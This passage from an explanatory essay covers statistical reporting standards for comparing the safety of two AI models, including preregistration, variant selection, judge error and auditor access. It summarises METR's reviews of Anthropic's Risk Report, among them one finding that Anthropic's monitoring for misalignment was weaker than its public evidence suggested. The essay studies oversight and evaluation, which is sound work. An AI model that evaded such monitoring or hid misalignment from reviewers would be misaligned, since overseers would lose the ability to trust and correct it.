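None of this guidance is binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is law. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements are general enough that a lab could argue it meets them without reporting how many variants it tried.

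| Guidance | Status | Covers paired results? | Covers number of model variants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | voluntary draft | partly, through item-level results | not among the practices described above |
| International network | voluntary | no specific test | no, only settings tried on a model |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | voluntary to sign, linked to a binding law | only under general validity requirements | only under general validity requirements |
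| Anthropic's 2024 advice | one company's recommendations | yes | no |

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Its items include defining what the benchmark measures and stating whether it reuses an older dataset. A lab could adopt these items for its test set, but they don't cover how the lab chose the model.

### What an outside reviewer could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The reviews are useful here because METR describes what it had access to each time, although they concern catastrophic risk rather than a comparison of two safety interventions.

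For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions.

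Even this access affected METR's assessment. Examples missing from the public version led its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

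A reviewer who has only the lab's written account can check whether its argument is consistent, but has to trust the underlying data. For models A and B, the reviewer could confirm that a split of 27 to 12 gives a p-value of 0.024, but would need access to the lab's run logs to find out whether it had tried 40 variants or 140.

METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the report, on risks from AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the two reviews cover different subjects, the disagreement over the threshold can't be attributed to the extra access.

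Outside review can also change a lab's claims. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR then wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### Preregistration for a model comparison

To preregister a comparison, a lab writes down its hypothesis, the data it will use and the analysis it will run before it sees the results, then files the plan with a date it can't alter. The international network also includes the draft report in the plan. Evaluators write the report with blanks for the numbers, have colleagues review it, and only then start work on the model. This brings out disagreements about what would count as success before anyone knows who will benefit.

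For the confirmation test of B, the plan could fit on a page:

- **Models:** the exact files for A and B, the deployed system prompt and the temperature.
- **Requests:** 1,900 new harmful requests, assigned by whole behaviour, with near-duplicates removed before either model answers. This is the number needed for 80% power if B's true lead is 2.3 points.
- **Grading:** the rules for a failure, the people or judge who apply them, and what happens to empty or unclear answers.
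- **Analysis:** one mid-p McNemar test at the 0.05 threshold and a Bonett-Price interval, or their clustered equivalents if the requests are related.
- **Decision:** what the lab will do if B passes, if it fails, and if the interval is too wide to tell.
- **Publication:** the lab reports the result whatever it is.

Labs are more likely to leave out the decision line than any other. Without it, a lab that finds a 1-point lead can call the result "directionally consistent" and release B, even though it might have called the same lead disappointing a month earlier.

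The plan should also include a new test on harmless requests, since the earlier 250 were too few to rule out a 3-point increase in refusals. Setting the 3-point margin now prevents the lab from widening it later to let B pass.

Preregistration doesn't make the requests more representative or the judge more accurate. A lab that preregisters can still depart from its plan for a good reason, such as discovering that the software had cut off long answers. It then reports both the planned and the changed analysis and explains the change.

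### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

In most sciences, preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to an analysis. Existing language models can be queried at any time, so a researcher can try twenty grading prompts and then register the one that gave the desired result. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that the researcher settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

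They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The right answer was presumably always "human". In the other, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same combination produced a false effect on the next model. The last column of the table is a count from their published results.

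| Task | False effects | Recurred on the next model | False effects among all valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) | 24% |

In the diary task, a combination that had misled one model misled the next in 27% of cases, compared with 24% for an average combination. A researcher who searched for a convenient error would therefore have gained almost nothing from it after the next release. In the review task, a combination that had misled one model was about twice as likely as an average combination to mislead the next, so the researcher would have kept some of the advantage.

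But most of the diary effects were tiny. If each of 100 pairs were decided by a coin toss, the second day would win at least 53 of them about 31% of the time. Only 2 of the 44 effects reached 59%, the rate that Thomas and colleagues give for a significant result. Chance effects this small would tend to disappear with any new model, so the experiment is weaker evidence about large, stable biases, such as a judge's preference for cautious language.

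Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had misled the previous model did not mislead this one. Seven cases are too few to say much, but the wait for a qualifying model can be short. A researcher starting on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days.

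The lab could use this idea for its judge by committing to grade the confirmation answers with the next suitable model. It would have to define "suitable" in a way an outsider can check, such as a minimum agreement with human labels on each model's answers. This would stop the lab from choosing the judge that favours B, but the new judge might favour B anyway, so the lab would still need human labels to correct the result.

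The lab could also commit to applying the old and new safety training to its next base model. That would test the training method on a model that nobody could have tuned it for, though one run of each method would still be a small sample. The lab doesn't need to wait for anyone's release to test B itself, because fresh requests already provide data that didn't exist during development.

### A minimum report

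Nine lines would give a reader enough to assess most comparisons like this one.

The lab should begin its report by stating its claim and the population the claim covers, since these determine which uncertainty matters. The claim "B fails less often than A on requests like these" needs a different uncertainty interval from the claim "the new training produces safer models". NIST likewise asks evaluators to define which accuracy they are estimating. The lab should also explain how it obtained the requests. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items.

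The **number of items and clusters** comes next, because 300 requests can carry as little information as 81 independent ones if they are different phrasings of the same 30 behaviours.

The **paired table** contains four numbers and lets any reader redo the test. It also draws attention to the requests that only the new model fails. For B there are 12, few enough for someone to read them all and report how serious they are. Doing so partly answers the Princeton researchers' point about severity. The **difference with its interval** goes beside the table, so readers see the size of the improvement as well as its p-value.

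**All variants and looks** means every model version the lab scored on the set and every time it checked the results. The **selection rule** needs its own line because it determines whether scoring 40 variants badly distorts a result or doesn't distort it at all. If the lab had committed to the last checkpoint of one configuration before scoring anything, the other 39 scores wouldn't inflate B's score.

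For **judge error**, the lab reports the judge's version, the number of human labels for each model and the corrected difference. A single agreement figure for both models can hide a bias towards one of them. The lab also lists **earlier uses of the set**, so that readers can tell whether the requests could have influenced the models. The last line gives the **confirmation result**, and a lab that has none should say so rather than delete the line.

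For models A and B, the completed report looks like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and target | B fails less often than A on harmful requests of the kind in this set. The lab makes no claim about other models trained the same way. |
| Items and clusters | 300 requests with one answer each, treated as independent. If they were 30 behaviours in 10 phrasings, with a correlation of 0.3, the interval below would be −2.8 to 12.8 points. |
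| Paired table | Both fail: 18. Only A fails: 27. Only B fails: 12. Neither fails: 243. |
| Difference and interval | 5 points in B's favour, 95% interval 0.8 to 9.1 (Bonett-Price). Exact McNemar p = 0.024. Neither figure allows for selection. |
| Variants and looks | 40 variants: 8 configurations with 5 checkpoints each, all scored on the full set. |
| Selection rule | Fewest failures on these 300 requests. Corrected p = 0.95 (Bonferroni), or about 0.35 with a correlation of 0.5 between leads. Shrunken lead: 2.3 points. |
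| Judge error | People graded both models' answers to 60 random requests. Corrected lead: 1.7 points, 95% interval −5.4 to 8.8, without allowance for selection. |
| Earlier uses | The lab used the set to compare all 40 variants. It now counts as a development set. |
| Confirmation result | Not yet run. |

Adding the two corrections together could count the same error twice. Human grading lowered B's lead over A by 3.3 points, and luck in picking the best of 40 equally good variants would account for about 3.2. Subtracting both would leave B 1.5 points worse than A. But part of B's luck may have been that the judge missed its failures, which human grading already corrects. A confirmation test with human grading avoids the problem.

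For people who won't read the table, a lab could summarize the result in one sentence: "B, the best of 40 variants, failed on 30 of our 300 development requests and A failed on 45, but the difference is not significant after correction, and we have not yet tested B on new requests." The evidence supports this summary, but not the more impressive claim of "a third fewer failures".

The lab should keep everything someone would need to check what it publishes. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) lists such records for evaluations in which a judge analyses an agent's transcripts, including the original transcripts, the rule for choosing runs, the judge's settings and results, the analysis code and the software versions. With these, an outsider can recheck the stored verdicts without running the judge again.

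### Secrecy

The minimum report contains no training details and none of the requests, which a lab may fear other developers would train on or attackers would take ideas from. The number and design of a lab's variants could reveal something about its training methods, but a competitor learns very little from the counts 18, 27, 12 and 243, or from the fact that the lab tried 40 variants.

The requests, answers and run logs are more sensitive, but the lab can show them to an auditor in confidence. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for Anthropic's current arrangement with METR, which is that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and METR publishes its own conclusions.

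An auditor with such access could settle the main questions about B in a few days by recalculating the paired table, counting the variants in the logs and regrading a random sample of answers. The auditor should choose the sample, because a lab that chose it could hide the judge's mistakes.

When a lab discloses evidence confidentially, other readers can't check it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement on the rest. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers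 would most want to see that kind of evidence for themselves.

A safety comparison should need far less redaction, because its most important facts are counts. The contract with the auditor should prohibit the lab from redacting the paired table, the number of variants or the confirmation result.

A lab can also prove when it wrote a plan that it wants to keep secret for now. It publishes the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and reveals the plan to the auditor or the public later.

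### Speed and cost

Nearly all of the report comes from results that the lab already has, so it should add little delay, even for a team under pressure when labs release models within weeks of each other. If the lab has saved the item-level scores, a program can fill in the paired table, the interval and the corrections within minutes. Grading the 120 answers to the 60 requests with human labels takes about four hours, at two minutes per answer.

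The confirmation test takes the most work. Two models answering 1,900 requests would generate 3,800 answers, less than a third of the 12,000 that the lab generated to compare its variants, but people would need about 127 hours to grade them, and someone has to write the new requests. If the judge graded the answers to all 1,900 requests and people graded the answers to a random 300, human grading would fall to 20 hours. With a judge as inaccurate as the one in the example, though, this plan could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more, roughly twice the lead that the lab expects.

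Some decisions don't require the full test. If A and B cost the same to run and B refuses no more harmless requests, the lab loses little by releasing B on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't advertise an improvement. The full test is worth running when the lab wants to remove another safeguard because B is supposed to be safer, or when it plans to use the new training for years. A lab that must release before the test is finished can publish the report with the last line marked "not yet run" and update it later.

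Cost is a harder problem for small outside evaluators. The international network leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with few resources should follow first. For comparisons, reporting the paired table and the number of variants would be a sensible start, because both take almost no work and often change the conclusion.

### Gaming the report

A lab could fill in every line and still mislead by leaving early variants out of the count as debugging runs, or by registering ten plans privately and revealing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point to existing defences against the second trick. AsPredicted, a public registry, flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF, another registry, makes every plan public after a set period. They also cite evidence that checklists have limited effect when researchers only report on themselves.

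An automatic run log is harder to manipulate than a form, because an auditor can check the number of variants in the report against it. If someone outside the training team holds the confirmation requests, the team would need that person's help to run a secret trial. A lab could still copy the requests or run an unlogged test on another computer, but that would be deliberate fraud, which is rarer than forgetting the variants that didn't work.

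Reporting the number of variants tried could also put honest labs at a disadvantage. A lab that reports 40 variants looks worse than a rival that gives no number, even if the rival tried 400. Readers can prevent this by treating a missing number as unknown instead of assuming that the lab tried only one variant. They wouldn't have to assume many variants to doubt B's lead, which stops being significant once the lab has tried three.
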